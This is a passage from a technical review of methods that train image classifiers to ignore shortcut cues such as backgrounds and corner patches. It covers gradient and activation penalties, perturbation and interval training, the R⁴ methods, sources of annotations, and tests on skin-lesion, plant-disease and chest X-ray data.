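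The new content in the altered region can be random, a different value, or the same region of another image from the same category. The last option would not remove a perfect shortcut. For example, if the shade of a square encodes the category, a square from another image of that category has the same shade.

On a version of Decoy MNIST with pictures of clothing instead of digits, ordinary training gave 48% accuracy on the test images. Random replacement raised this to 82% with one altered copy per training image and to 85% with three, the same accuracy as with the squared-gradient penalty. The corrections came from a simulated user who never made a mistake. Unlike a gradient penalty, random replacement also works with classifiers that are not differentiable.

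### Matching the activations of two versions of an image

Viviano and colleagues also developed a method that trains on the full image and uses the edited one only for comparison. ActDiff, short for "activation difference", adds the distance between the network's internal activations for the two versions to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,\left\| o(x_{\text{masked}}) - o(x) \right\|_2$$

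Here *x* is the full image, *x*_masked is the same image with its background pixels shuffled, and *o* stands for the activations of a late layer. If the background does not affect that layer, the distance is zero.

In the three-weight network, the first step computes 1 × object + 2 × background. If both inputs are 1 and the edit changes the background to 0, the sum falls from 3 to 1, so the distance is 2. This distance depends only on the background weight, so the penalty lowers that weight and leaves the object's weight unchanged. In a deeper network, training can also reduce the distance by shrinking all activations in the layer, which leaves the shortcut in place if later weights grow to compensate.

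A variant replaces the distance with a second network, which learns to tell from the classifier's activations whether the background was shuffled, while the classifier learns to make the activations for the two versions indistinguishable. On the pictures of crosses, both methods stopped the classifier from relying on the shortcut and moved attribution off the corner box, though the variant was much harder to train. On X-rays, better attribution maps no longer meant better accuracy.

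### Random and worst-case noise

Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, add random Gaussian noise to the irrelevant pixels and leave the relevant ones intact. The strength of the noise determines how much of the surroundings remains recognisable. They keep some context because it can help when the object is hard to make out. For example, the glare of a flame may hide a matchstick, but the flame is still evidence that the matchstick is there. They train on images without a mask as usual, without adding noise.

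Noise was added to the irrelevant regions of training images from a collection of more than a million, covering all 1,000 ImageNet categories. Combining the noise with a gradient penalty raised accuracy by about 12 points on images with noisy irrelevant regions and by 0.58 points on ordinary images. Because the noisy test images resemble the noisy training images, the larger gain does not show how well the network would perform on images with new, realistic backgrounds.

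Random noise is also unlikely to produce the change that would mislead the network most. Heo and colleagues therefore train against the worst change within a limit:

$$\mathcal{L} = \ell(f(x), y) + \alpha \max_{|\epsilon_i| \le \kappa} \ell\big(f(x + \epsilon \odot m),\, y\big)$$

where ℓ is the cross-entropy loss and *m* is 1 on irrelevant pixels and 0 elsewhere, so only irrelevant pixels change. No pixel may change by more than κ, and α sets the weight of the extra term. Finding the exact maximum is impractical for a deep network, and they use two approximations.

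One method, *projected gradient descent*, searches for the change to the irrelevant pixels that raises the loss most. The software computes how to change those pixels to raise the loss, takes a small step in that direction, and cuts back any change larger than the limit κ. It repeats this seven times but can still miss the worst change.

The other, *interval bound propagation*, passes a range of values through the network instead of a single value. If the object in the three-weight network is at 1 and the background can be anywhere between 0 and 2, the weighted sum and the score both lie between 1 and 5. In the worst case, a score of 1, the correct label has a probability of 0.73 and the loss is 0.31, compared with 0.049 for the original image. Lowering the background weight narrows the range and reduces the worst-case loss.

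Training against perturbations also works for images where the ReLU unit is inactive, which a gradient penalty misses. Suppose an image from the other category has an object value of −1 and a background value of 0. The sum is −1, so the unit outputs zero. If the background rises to 1, the unit becomes active and the probability of the correct label drops from 0.50 to 0.27. The training penalises this drop.

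The computed range always contains every possible output, but it can be far too wide. If two units carry the same background value, between 0 and 2, and a third subtracts one from the other, the true result is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −2 to 2. Such errors build up from layer to layer, so Heo and colleagues recommend intervals only for networks with fewer than four layers. On skin-lesion images, training took 2.2 times as long as usual with intervals, 4.9 times as long with the search, and 2.3 times as long with a gradient penalty.

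### Why a gradient penalty acts only near the training images

Heo and colleagues argue that a gradient penalty has a more basic weakness than inactive units. It controls the slope at the training images but not between them. For example, cos(2π*x*) has a slope of zero at every whole number, yet it falls from 1 to −1 between *x* = 0 and *x* = 0.5. If all the training images had whole-number values of *x*, the penalty would be zero even though the output depends strongly on *x*.

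They prove two theorems about this for Gaussian-process regression, which starts from a probability distribution over functions and updates it to fit the data. The model predicts a number from two features, the second of which is the shortcut. Each feature has a length scale, roughly the distance over which the function changes little, so a large length scale means a smooth function. The inverse square of each length scale has the same Gamma prior, with mean *a*/*b*. A small *a*/*b* therefore smooths the function along the relevant feature as well as the shortcut.

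The first theorem assumes that the prediction's derivative with respect to the shortcut is exactly zero at every training point, which is the best a gradient penalty can achieve. Shifting the shortcut by δ still changes the prediction by at least an amount proportional to δ × *a*/*b* times a factor that depends on the input. The proof uses an approximation for inputs that are much farther than δ from the training points along the shortcut. Under these assumptions, only strong smoothing can make the prediction insensitive to the shortcut everywhere.

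The second theorem concerns training against perturbations. It assumes that this training has brought the loss below a small threshold in part of the input space. Let *C* be the greatest distance, along the shortcut, from any possible input to the nearest input in that part. Changing the shortcut then changes the prediction by at most

$$2C\,\frac{a}{b}\,\delta_{\max} f_{\max}$$

where δ_max is the greatest distance along the shortcut from a possible input to the nearest training point, and *f*_max is the largest prediction. If the loss is low everywhere, *C* is zero and the prediction cannot change, even without strong smoothing.

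This theorem does not show that any particular training method achieves a small *C*. If the perturbations are smaller than the differences between real backgrounds, *C* can remain large. The theorems also don't cover neural networks. Heo and colleagues show separately that, in networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, the output can change when the irrelevant features change, even if all gradients for those features are zero on the training images. The possible change grows with the size of the weights.

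Heo and colleagues illustrated the argument with a two-dimensional example. They trained a three-layer network to classify points in a plane while ignoring their vertical position, so the ideal boundary between the categories is a pair of vertical lines. With a gradient penalty alone, the boundary was vertical near the training points but curved elsewhere. Adding strong weight decay, which smooths the whole network by penalizing large weights, straightened the boundary. Training with intervals produced nearly vertical lines without weight decay.

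### Why noise fails when the irrelevant region is large

Training against perturbations has its own weakness, which Heo and colleagues demonstrate with random noise. Suppose that *D* irrelevant pixels each equal the label exactly, while one relevant feature equals the label plus Gaussian noise with a variance of 1/*K*. During training, the software adds independent noise with a variance of 1 to each irrelevant pixel. A linear model then gives each irrelevant pixel a weight of 1/(*D* + *K*), and the relevant feature a weight of

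$$\frac{K}{K + D}$$

With *K* = 10, the relevant feature's weight is 0.5 when there are 10 irrelevant pixels and 0.1 when there are 90. The noise differs from pixel to pixel, so it largely cancels out when the model averages the irrelevant pixels. The average of 90 such pixels has a variance of 1/90, so it predicts the label more precisely than the relevant feature, which has a variance of 1/10.

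If the software shifted all the irrelevant pixels by the same random amount, averaging would not cancel the noise. The relevant feature's weight would then be *K*/(*K* + 1), or 0.91, regardless of the number of irrelevant pixels. This may be one advantage of replacing a whole background instead of adding noise to each pixel separately.

The formula applies to averaging over noise. A worst-case change shifts every pixel in the most harmful direction, so its effects add up instead of cancelling. Heo and colleagues still expect worst-case training to be less effective on large regions, because the search for the worst change gets harder as the number of pixels grows. They therefore add a gradient penalty to the perturbation loss.

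### Tests on digits, leaves and skin lesions

Heo and colleagues built a harder version of Decoy MNIST because all the methods did well on the original. One half of each image contains a digit and the other half contains a colour that reveals the label, and the two halves swap places at random. In the test images, the colour matches a different digit. The validation images have the same mismatch, so the researchers chose training settings using shifted images, which developers often lack.

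Their second dataset comes from Schramowski and colleagues and shows discs of sugar beet leaf lying on agar, a jelly that keeps the tissue alive. The task is to tell healthy leaves from those infected with the fungus *Cercospora beticola*. Only about half of the infected samples had visible spots, yet a network trained on hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths of light, reached 99% accuracy. Attribution maps showed that the network was using the agar.

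There are no test images of leaves on other surfaces, so researchers construct them by filling the background with a uniform colour. The choice of colour strongly affects the scores. When Schramowski and colleagues used the average colour of the background, their ordinary hyperspectral network scored 81%, and one trained with a penalty on Grad-CAM maps scored 87%. When they used the average of the whole image, leaf included, the scores were 50% and 82%. Heo and colleagues, who used the whole-image average, acknowledge that any method that makes the network rely less on the background can do well on such a test.

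The third dataset is the ISIC skin-lesion collection with the coloured patches. The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over three runs.

| Training method | Harder Decoy MNIST | Plant disease | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% |
| Squared-gradient penalty | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% |
| Random noise | 19.5% | 64.5% | 55.2% |
| Worst-case search | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% |
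| Intervals | 47.6% | 73.8% | 64.2% |
| Search + gradient penalty | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% |
| Intervals + gradient penalty | 95.0% | 80.1% | 65.2% |

The combinations had by far their largest advantage on the digits, where half the image is irrelevant. Heo and colleagues looked at the gradients to find out why, and each method turned out to correct a weakness of the other. The gradient penalty alone flattened the network's response to both the colour and the digit, so the median gradient on the coloured half was only 0.0023 but still 26% as large as the gradient on the digit. With intervals alone, the gradient on the colour was only 5% as large as that on the digit, but its absolute size was 6.7.

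When Heo and colleagues reduced the limit on perturbation size from 3 to 0.1 and kept the same gradient penalty, worst-group accuracy on the digits dropped from 95.8% to 30.0%. This fits the second theorem, since smaller perturbations cover less of the space between the training colours and the test colours.

The combinations helped much less on the other two datasets. For plant disease, the search did slightly better without the gradient penalty than with it. For skin lesions, the result for the gradient penalty alone had a standard deviation of 7.4 points between runs, so its difference from the best combination may be partly due to chance.

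On skin lesions, with the search and the gradient penalty together, accuracy on benign lesions without a patch rose from 55.9% to 69.6%, but accuracy on malignant lesions fell from 79.6% to 70.4%. Worst-group accuracy improved because benign lesions without a patch were the weakest group, even though the network missed more cancers.

The networks also kept using the patches. When Heo and colleagues painted over the patches in benign images with an average colour, accuracy on these images fell from 99.0% to 62.2% after training with the search, and from 99.6% to 82.5% after training with intervals and the gradient penalty. These figures also varied widely between runs, but a network that ignored the patches should have lost little or no accuracy.

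All of these networks were small. The digit classifier had three fully connected layers, and the other two had four convolutional and three fully connected layers, without pretraining. CDEP did poorly in Heo and colleagues' tests, with a worst-group accuracy of 10.0% on the digits. They suggest that the networks were the reason, since Rieger and colleagues had used a pretrained VGG16 for skin lesions.

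### Penalising the gradient around each image

Ghitu, Piratla and Wicker (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, combine the two ideas in a single term. Two of them had worked on the 2023 method. The new one, R⁴ ("robustly right for the right reasons"), penalises the largest gradient on the irrelevant pixels that occurs anywhere within a range of changes to those pixels:

$$\mathcal{L} = \ell(f(x), y) + \lambda \max_{\|\xi\| \le \varepsilon} \left\| m \odot \nabla_x f(x + m \odot \xi) \right\|_2$$

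For cos(2π*x*), an ordinary gradient penalty at *x* = 0 is zero. With a range of 0.25 on either side, R⁴ penalises a slope of 2π, or about 6.3. A function whose slope never exceeds *g* over a distance ε can change by at most *g* × ε, so a small penalty guarantees a small change in output throughout the range. Ghitu and colleagues derive a looser limit, *g*ε(1 + ε/2). Their proof assumes that a limit on the gradient also limits how fast the gradient changes, which is not true in general. The simpler limit, *g* × ε, does not need this assumption.

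Rand-R⁴, Adv-R⁴ and Cert-R⁴ are three ways to approximate the maximum. Rand-R⁴ tries random changes and keeps the worst, Adv-R⁴ searches for a bad change step by step, and Cert-R⁴ computes intervals for the gradient. Rand-R⁴ and Adv-R⁴ can underestimate the maximum, while Cert-R⁴ overestimates it. The formulas for all three measure how far the gradient moves from its value at the original image. For a linear model, this distance is zero however much the model relies on the background, so the loss also has to include the gradient at the original image.

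The tests used the original Decoy MNIST, with its small corner square, so the digit results cannot be compared with those of Heo and colleagues. Decoy DERM is a similar set of skin images in which a coloured corner patch encodes the label. The table again shows worst-group accuracy.

| Training method | Decoy MNIST | Decoy DERM | Skin lesions | Plant disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.4% | 48.4% | 51.7% | 52.5% |
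| Squared-gradient penalty | 85.4% | 68.3% | 63.0% | 64.8% |
| Intervals + gradient penalty | 88.1% | 70.1% | 70.9% | 76.0% |
| Rand-R⁴ | 88.9% | 69.5% | 78.2% | 66.5% |
| Adv-R⁴ | 89.5% | 70.5% | 66.7% | 79.2% |
| Cert-R⁴ | 94.7% | 78.1% | 71.5% | 82.3% |

Cert-R⁴ was the best method on three of the four datasets. On the fourth, skin lesions, Rand-R⁴ did best, and Cert-R⁴ was only 0.6 points ahead of the older combination, with a standard deviation of 9.2 points. However, Rand-R⁴ varied by 29 points between runs on plant disease. Ghitu and colleagues report that their approach consistently reduces misclassifications by 20% compared with earlier methods. Their claim holds for average accuracy on these four datasets if one picks the best version of R⁴ for each, but Cert-R⁴ alone reduced errors on skin lesions by about 12% compared with the older combination.

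Their experiments also support the argument about smoothing. Removing annotations from the Decoy MNIST training set while leaving weight decay unchanged barely affected the accuracy of the older methods, but changing the weight decay lowered it quickly. Much of the benefit that earlier work attributed to annotations on this dataset may therefore have come from weight decay. Cert-R⁴ needed no weight decay there, and its accuracy collapsed only when no annotations were left.

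Of the mistakes in the annotations, enlarging the marked areas did the most harm, while shrinking them did little. These annotations marked irrelevant areas, and an enlarged area can cover part of the object and train the network to ignore it. Enlarged boxes did little harm with the Energy loss, where the boxes marked relevant areas.

Cert-R⁴ has the same difficulty with large networks as other interval methods. Its accuracy fell rapidly when Ghitu and colleagues added or removed layers without retuning it. For a pretrained ResNet-18, they report results only for the other two versions, tested on photographs from six ImageNet categories. Adv-R⁴ kept accuracy at 99.1%, the same as ordinary training, and raised relative core sensitivity from 48.5 to 68.5. This measure has a maximum of 100, and higher values mean that the network depends more on relevant pixels than on irrelevant ones.

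## Who marks the regions and what the marks cost

In many of the experiments above, exact annotations took almost no work because the researchers had planted the shortcut and knew where it was. For ordinary photographs or scans, a developer needs another source of annotations, and that source determines how much human work they take and which annotation errors the classifier will learn from.

| Source of the region | What a person does | Typical error |
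|---|---|---|
| Expert masks and boxes | Outlines the object or lesion on each image | Boxes include some of the surroundings |
| Eye tracking | Looks at the image while a device records the gaze | Misses what people see without looking straight at it |
| Click maps | Paints the most informative parts for a few seconds | Covers a distinctive part, such as a face, and omits the rest |
| Approval of proposed regions | Judges a few examples, and software marks the other images | Omits any cue that the software did not propose |
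| Language prompts | Names the object and likely backgrounds once per dataset | Repeats consistent mistakes of the model that locates the object |

### Expert marks and eye tracking

Medical images usually need a specialist to annotate them, which keeps annotated collections small. In *Hybrid Explanation-Guided Learning for Transformer-Based Chest X-Ray Diagnosis*, Shu, Luo and colleagues (2025) used boxes drawn by experts for 3,578 patients, a small subset of a large public collection from the NIH. They call manual annotation costly and time-consuming, and combine it with a second loss that needs no boxes. This loss compares the network's attention maps for different diseases and encourages them to differ. The network found 69.7% of atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) cases, compared with 64.9% and 63.8% for two existing methods. The test images came from the same collection as the training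 images, so the gain may not carry over to another hospital.

Specialists may not have to mark every image. In experiments by Rao and colleagues, boxes on only 1% of the photographs moved attribution onto the objects, and training with the Energy loss worked about as well with loosely drawn boxes as with exact ones.

Eye tracking requires no drawing, but it needs special equipment and a carefully designed experiment. Gong, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) also point out in *AutoFocus-IL* that a person's gaze rests on one point at a time while peripheral vision takes in other parts of the scene, so a gaze map can omit evidence the person used. Because large-scale eye tracking is expensive, some researchers record mouse movements instead. Salicon, the best-known collection of this kind, covers 10,000 images, which is few for training a deep network.

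### Click maps from a game

To get more annotations, Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues (2018) turned the work into an online game called ClickMe, described in *Learning what and where to attend*. A player saw an ImageNet photograph with its category written above it and painted the parts most informative for recognising it. Meanwhile, a neural network classified a version of the image that showed only the painted parts. The round ended when the correct category was among the network's top five answers, or after 7 seconds. Faster rounds earned more points, and the top players won gift cards.

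Between February and September 2017, 1,235 players produced 472,946 maps for 196,499 images. Each map took 7 seconds or less, so the full set took at most about 920 hours of play. An earlier version paired two human players, but matching them was so difficult that it produced maps for only a few hundred images.

Maps by two players for the same image had an average rank correlation of 0.58, where 1 means that all locations rank in the same order in both maps. Maps of different images still had a correlation of 0.18, probably in part because people tend to paint near the centre. Players nearly always painted the faces of animals, even snakes, and often the fronts of vehicles. A training procedure that treats everything unpainted as irrelevant will penalise the network for using the rest of the animal.

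Linsley and colleagues tested whether people could recognize a picture's content from the painted parts alone. They gave 120 participants about half a second to decide whether a partly hidden picture showed an animal. Accuracy peaked with 6% of the image visible when ClickMe maps set the order in which parts were revealed, but only with the whole image visible when Salicon maps set it. People looking freely at a picture evidently look at many things that do not help identify the object.

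The team then trained a ResNet-50 with an added attention module, which strengthens or weakens the network's activations at each location. An extra loss term penalised differences between the module's attention and the click map. The table gives the share of test images for which the network's top answer was wrong. For the first column, the team trained and tested only on images from the game. For the second, they trained on all of ImageNet, with click maps for about 16% of the images.

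| Network | Error, game images only | Error, all of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 63.7% | 28.6% |
| With attention module | 53.9% | 27.3% |
| With module and boxes | 58.1% | 27.2% |
| With module and click maps | 49.3% | 26.2% |

The boxes here were rectangles around the painted area, so they often differed from ordinary object boxes. On the smaller dataset, training with them made the network less accurate than training without annotations, probably because this loss, like L1, rewards attention that fills the whole box. Click maps helped in both settings, but all these test images were matched, so the results do not show whether the network had stopped using shortcuts.

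### Aligning networks with people

ClickMe maps can also be used to measure how far networks and people agree on what matters in an image. In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) used rank correlation to compare the maps with the input gradients of 84 networks. They divided each correlation by the agreement between groups of people, so a score of 100% means a network agrees with people as well as people agree with each other.

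The highest agreement with the click maps was 38%, for a DenseNet-121. Among networks more accurate than this one, agreement fell as accuracy rose. The most accurate, a ConvNeXt, classified 85.8% of ImageNet images correctly but scored only 22% on agreement. An average of all the click maps, which mostly marks the centre, agreed with individual maps better than half of the networks did. Part of any improvement in this score could therefore come from favouring the centre.

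To raise agreement, Fel and colleagues added a loss, the *neural harmonizer*, that compares the network's input gradient with the click map at several resolutions. Before each comparison, it rescales both maps to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then sets negative values to zero. For a four-cell map with values of 1, 2, 3 and 6, the mean is 3, so only the last cell has a positive value after rescaling (about 1.6). Multiplying the whole map by ten gives the same result, so the loss depends on which areas stand out and not on the overall size of the gradients.

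Agreement for a vision transformer rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its ImageNet accuracy rose by 4%. A VGG16 and a ResNet-50 improved similarly, while an EfficientNet-B0 gained agreement but almost no accuracy. For the VGG16 and the ResNet-50, the researchers confirmed that their training settings without the harmonizer only matched published accuracy. They describe no such check for the transformer, so some of its accuracy gain could come from the settings.

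The loss directly rewards agreement between gradients and click maps, so a rise in that score was to be expected. In a second test, Fel and colleagues showed 199 people pictures with between 1% and 100% of the important parts visible, and recorded how quickly accuracy improved as more became visible. The harmonized transformer's accuracy followed the human pattern more closely than the ordinary transformer's, although the loss did not require this. The team did not test the networks on images where a known shortcut had changed.

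### Approving what software proposes

With ClickMe, a person still had to paint regions on every annotated image. In *Salient ImageNet* (2021), Singla and Feizi reduced this work by asking people to judge visual features that each occur in many images.

1. **Choose candidate features.** The last layer before the output of a ResNet-50 has 2,048 units, and each tends to respond to a recognisable visual pattern. The network had undergone adversarial training, which makes these patterns easier for people to interpret. For each category, the software multiplies a unit's average activation by the weight that connects it to the category's score. A unit with an average activation of 2 and a weight of 0.3 contributes 0.6. The software keeps the five units with the largest contributions.
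2. **Ask people about them.** Workers see the five images that activate the unit most, with heat maps, and versions of the images altered to exaggerate the pattern. They decide whether the pattern belongs to the main object, to a separate object or to the background. Five workers judge each unit, and the majority decides.
3. **Extend the answer to more images.** The software finds the 65 training images of the category with the highest activation of that unit. The unit's activation map on each image becomes a soft mask.
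4. **Check the result.** Other workers compare the most and least strongly activating of these images to see whether the maps still mark the same pattern.

In the first study, workers made 5,800 judgements on 1,160 combinations of a category and a unit, covering 232 categories. They classed 160 of the combinations as spurious, meaning that the unit responded to something outside the main object, such as the fingers next to a sticking plaster. The judgements produced masks for 52,521 images, about nine images per judgement. A final check on the larger sets of images confirmed 95% of the annotations.

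Singla and colleagues later extended the collection to all 1,000 ImageNet categories. They found at least one spurious feature in 357 categories, and all five features were spurious in 15 of them. The final check confirmed 96.5% of the combinations that workers had classed as part of the object but only 86.8% of the spurious ones, so masks for shortcuts are less reliable than masks for objects.

The method can mark only patterns that the five chosen units respond to. It may also miss cues without a definite location in the image, such as gender and race, the examples Singla and Feizi give. Even when workers understand a feature correctly, its mask can be wrong. For example, one heat map covered both a cougar and the wires in front of it. The exaggerated images showed that the unit responded to the wires, but a mask made from that heat map would also mark part of the cougar as irrelevant.

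The masks can also be used to test existing classifiers with little extra work. Singla and Feizi added noise to either the spurious or the object regions and measured the loss of accuracy. Four widely used ImageNet networks were about equally sensitive to noise in either region. For the category "drake", noise on any one of the spurious features lowered an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy by more than 40 points, while noise on any one of the bird's own features lowered it by less than 5.

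### Correcting a trained network

People can also wait until a network has learned something wrong and mark only that. In Schramowski and colleagues' interactive procedure, a person corrects wrong labels and marks irrelevant evidence in the network's explanations. The software uses the marks to alter training images or compute a localisation loss. After retraining, the person checks explanations for further images, and the cycle repeats.

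Nobody has to guess in advance which cues will cause trouble. In the plant-disease images, for example, the maps drew attention to the agar around the leaves. Repeating the steps can also expose a second shortcut after the first has gone. The skin-lesion network trained with CDEP kept using rulers after training penalised its reliance on the coloured patches, and someone checking its maps between rounds might have noticed this.

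In interactive correction, a person can correct a shortcut only if the explanation map shows it. Checking maps that turn out to be fine also takes time. Schramowski and colleagues used a simulated user in their clothing test, so the test did not measure how long real people would need or how often they would miss a shortcut.

### Regions from vision-language models

Vision-language models can find an object from a short description, so a person only has to write a few words per dataset. GALS (2022) uses such a model to turn a description of the task into a heat map for each training image, and penalises the classifier for relying on parts of the image outside the highlighted areas. One version uses a gradient penalty like that of Ross and colleagues.

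A newer method, R4RR ("Right for the Right Regions"), uses more precise maps. *Vision-Language Guided Evidence Alignment for Robust Classification* (Yang, 2026), an undergraduate thesis at Brown University, describes how the maps are made. The developer writes a prompt for the object, such as "bird", and lists likely backgrounds. CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, gives a rough Grad-CAM map for the prompt. The software refines this map with visual features from a second model, DINO. The combined system is the *teacher*, and the classifier that learns from its maps is the *student*.

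The student first trains on labels alone. Training then adds a Kullback–Leibler divergence loss that compares the student's map at the last convolutional layer with the teacher's map. The software rescales each map so that its values sum to 1, and the loss is high when the student's map gives little weight to places where the teacher's gives a lot. After training, the student runs without the teacher.

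Yang compared R4RR with GALS and ordinary training on three datasets. Two are versions of Waterbirds, in which the background matched the bird in 95% and 100% of training images. The third, RedMeat, contains photographs of five meat dishes, with noisy training images and cleaner test images. The table gives worst-group accuracy averaged over five runs, and the groups in RedMeat are the five dishes.

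| Training method | Waterbirds, 95% | Waterbirds, 100% | RedMeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.2% | 40.3% | 48.0% |
| GALS | 76.0% | 57.2% | 57.0% |
| R4RR | 87.1% | 84.8% | 60.9% |

R4RR's 84.8% is far above what Rao and colleagues achieved on Waterbirds-100, but the comparison is unfair. They used about 48 boxes, whereas R4RR had a map for every training image. They also removed mismatched birds from the validation set, while Yang chose training settings using a validation set in which each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds. A developer without images of mismatched birds could not tune the method this way. On the 95% version, a method that uses no regions did better than R4RR, with 90.4%.

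Better maps explain only part of R4RR's advantage over GALS. When Yang gave GALS the new maps, its worst-group accuracy on the 100% version was only 40.9%. R4RR's training procedure reached 72.6% or 76.2% with the old GALS maps, depending on which CLIP model produced the maps. The order of training also mattered, since using both losses from the start reduced R4RR's accuracy to 63.4%.

To test whether the teacher's mistakes would spread to the student, Yang inverted 15% of the maps so that they marked the background instead of the bird. Worst-group accuracy on the 100% version fell only from 84.8% to 84.0%. These errors affected an arbitrary subset of images, and the other 85% of the maps still marked the bird. A teacher that always included the water around ducks would be more harmful, because every duck picture would give the student the same wrong guidance. Yang acknowledges that the student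 may inherit such systematic errors.

AutoFocus-IL applies the idea to imitation learning, in which a network learns to drive a car or move a robot arm by copying recorded demonstrations. A vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, lists the objects that might matter in sampled frames. An object detector then draws boxes around them, and Qwen2.5-VL selects the ones relevant to the current action, such as a pedestrian on the road but usually not one on the pavement. The software places a soft-edged spot on each selected object, with fainter spots for its positions in recent frames, and the training loss penalises activations elsewhere.

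In a driving simulator, training with automatic maps raised the average score on unfamiliar routes from 12.2 to 30.2, on a measure that combines success, safety and efficiency. This was 1.7 points higher than the best of several methods trained with human gaze, but the difference is smaller than the standard error of the method's own score (2.8 points). Automatic maps therefore did about as well as gaze data in this test, and they don't require collecting gaze data from people. With a real robot arm, the method completed 28 of 40 attempts, compared with 8 of 40 for ordinary imitation.

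Gong and colleagues describe two ways the teacher can fail. The detector could not find the robot's gripper, so they had to train another one for it. The language model also rates importance only when an object enters or leaves the scene. If a pedestrian who is already in view steps onto a crossing, the map may still mark that person as irrelevant, and the loss then penalizes the network for responding.

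### Regions learned together with the classifier

ALIGN (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *From Attribution to Action*) uses neither annotators nor a vision-language model. It trains a small second network, the masker, alongside the classifier. For each image, the masker produces a mask with values between 0 and 1. It learns to select a region so that the classifier gives the correct label a high probability from that region alone and a low probability from the rest of the image. If those probabilities are 0.9 and 0.2, the difference is 0.7 and the penalty is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. Two further penalties keep the mask small and smooth. The classifier learns to match its Grad-CAM map to the mask, and the two networks take turns training.

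This procedure has no outside information about what people want the classifier to use. If the classifier recognises ducks by the water, a mask over the water gives the largest difference in probability, and the next step trains the classifier to rely on the water even more. A human mark or a prompt that names the bird would counteract this.

Hong and colleagues tested ALIGN on VLCS, which combines four photograph collections with the same five categories. They trained on one collection and tested on each of the others. ALIGN was the most accurate of five methods in 8 of the 12 pairings and less accurate than ordinary training in the other 4. Its average accuracy was 65.9%, compared with 64.6% for ordinary training.

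Hong and colleagues also replaced the masker with the Segment Anything Model, a general tool that outlines objects without being given the task. Its masks sometimes covered the scenery instead of the dog. On all four collections, training guided by these masks was 0.1 to 2.7 points less accurate on matched test images than the same training without guidance. The paper says that such external masks improve performance, but its accuracy figures for VLCS show the opposite.

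## Whether guided models generalise to images from a different source

In most of the tests described so far, researchers knew which cue would change between training and testing, often because they had planted it. When a classifier is used at another hospital or with another camera, many things change at once, and nobody can list them all in advance. Some studies have tested guided models under these conditions. Others took their test images from the same collections as their training images, so a good score is much weaker evidence that the model generalises to a new source.

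### Crosses, hospitals and X-ray views

Viviano and colleagues began with the common assumption in medical imaging that a network which generalises well relies on the right anatomy, and that its attribution maps show this. If so, correcting the maps during training should also raise accuracy on shifted images. They compared ordinary training of a ResNet-18 with GradMask, ActDiff and its variant, training on images with shuffled backgrounds, and the squared-gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues.

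To score a map, they kept as many of its highest-scoring pixels as the mask contains and calculated the IoU of those pixels with the mask. Because the two areas are the same size, an IoU of 0.33 means that half of the kept pixels lie inside the mask, and 0.60 means that three quarters do. They scored input gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion maps this way. An occlusion map shows how much the output changes when each cell of a 15 × 15 grid is blanked out in turn.

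On the generated pictures of crosses with a misleading corner box, networks whose maps had a higher IoU generally had a higher AUC on the test images. The networks trained on shuffled backgrounds were an exception.

The first medical test was to detect an enlarged heart in chest X-rays from the NIH and PadChest, a Spanish collection. In the training set, 90% of the patients with the condition came from PadChest and 10% from the NIH, and in the validation and test sets the proportions were reversed. Each set had equal numbers of sick and healthy patients and equal numbers from each source. A classifier that used only the hospital would therefore have an AUC of 0.90 on images with the training mix and 0.10 on the test images. Every image had the same annotation, a large circle that excluded the edges, because differences between the hospitals were visible far from the lungs.

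The second test used pneumonia images on which experts had drawn boxes. The misleading cue was the view, which is whether the X-ray beam passed through the patient from front to back or back to front. In training, 90% of the pneumonia cases had one view, and in testing 90% had the other. The table gives averages over ten runs, with IoU calculated from input gradients.

| Training method | AUC, hospital reversed | IoU | AUC, view reversed | IoU |
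|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Shuffled backgrounds | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff variant | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Squared-gradient penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

In the hospital test, GradMask and ActDiff improved both AUC and IoU. Training with shuffled backgrounds gave the highest AUC but a slightly lower IoU than ordinary training. An ordinary network reached an AUC of 0.93 when the hospital did not correlate with the disease, so even shuffling backgrounds recovered less than a third of the AUC lost to that correlation. Its results also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.09.

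In the view test, the ordinary network's AUC of 0.20 was far below chance, so it must have relied heavily on the view. ActDiff raised the AUC to 0.68 without improving the overlap. GradMask had the best overlap, but its AUC of 0.49 was no better than guessing. The large rise from 0.20 still suggests that GradMask made the network rely less on the view but did not train it to recognise pneumonia well. Across all runs on the two medical datasets, Viviano and colleagues found no positive correlation between IoU and AUC.

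#### Results without a shift

They also repeated both tests with no correlation between the disease and the hospital or view. No method meaningfully improved the results there, and some made them worse. For enlarged hearts, ActDiff's AUC was 0.63 and varied by 0.20 between runs, compared with 0.93 for ordinary training. For pneumonia, ordinary training reached 0.76, ActDiff 0.60 and shuffled backgrounds 0.50.

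Viviano and colleagues suspected that they had not tried small enough values of λ, so they lowered the minimum from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻¹⁶ and searched again. On enlarged hearts, ActDiff then matched ordinary training, because a λ that small turns the penalty off. On pneumonia, its score remained at 0.61. They attribute this to the small boxes, which may make the penalty strong even at a tiny λ, and to the difficulty of finding good settings with limited computing time.

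The wider search also casts doubt on ActDiff's best result. With the view reversed, the λ selected for the pneumonia task was about 10⁻¹², and AUC was 0.71, slightly higher than the original 0.68. A penalty that weak should have almost no effect on the weights, so something else may have produced the gain. The learning rate is one possible cause, since it was 0.000017 in this run and about 0.01 for the ordinary network. However, the search for the ordinary network covered almost the same range, and the selected rate was still about 0.01, so the learning rate may not fully explain the gain.

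#### Choosing settings without shifted images

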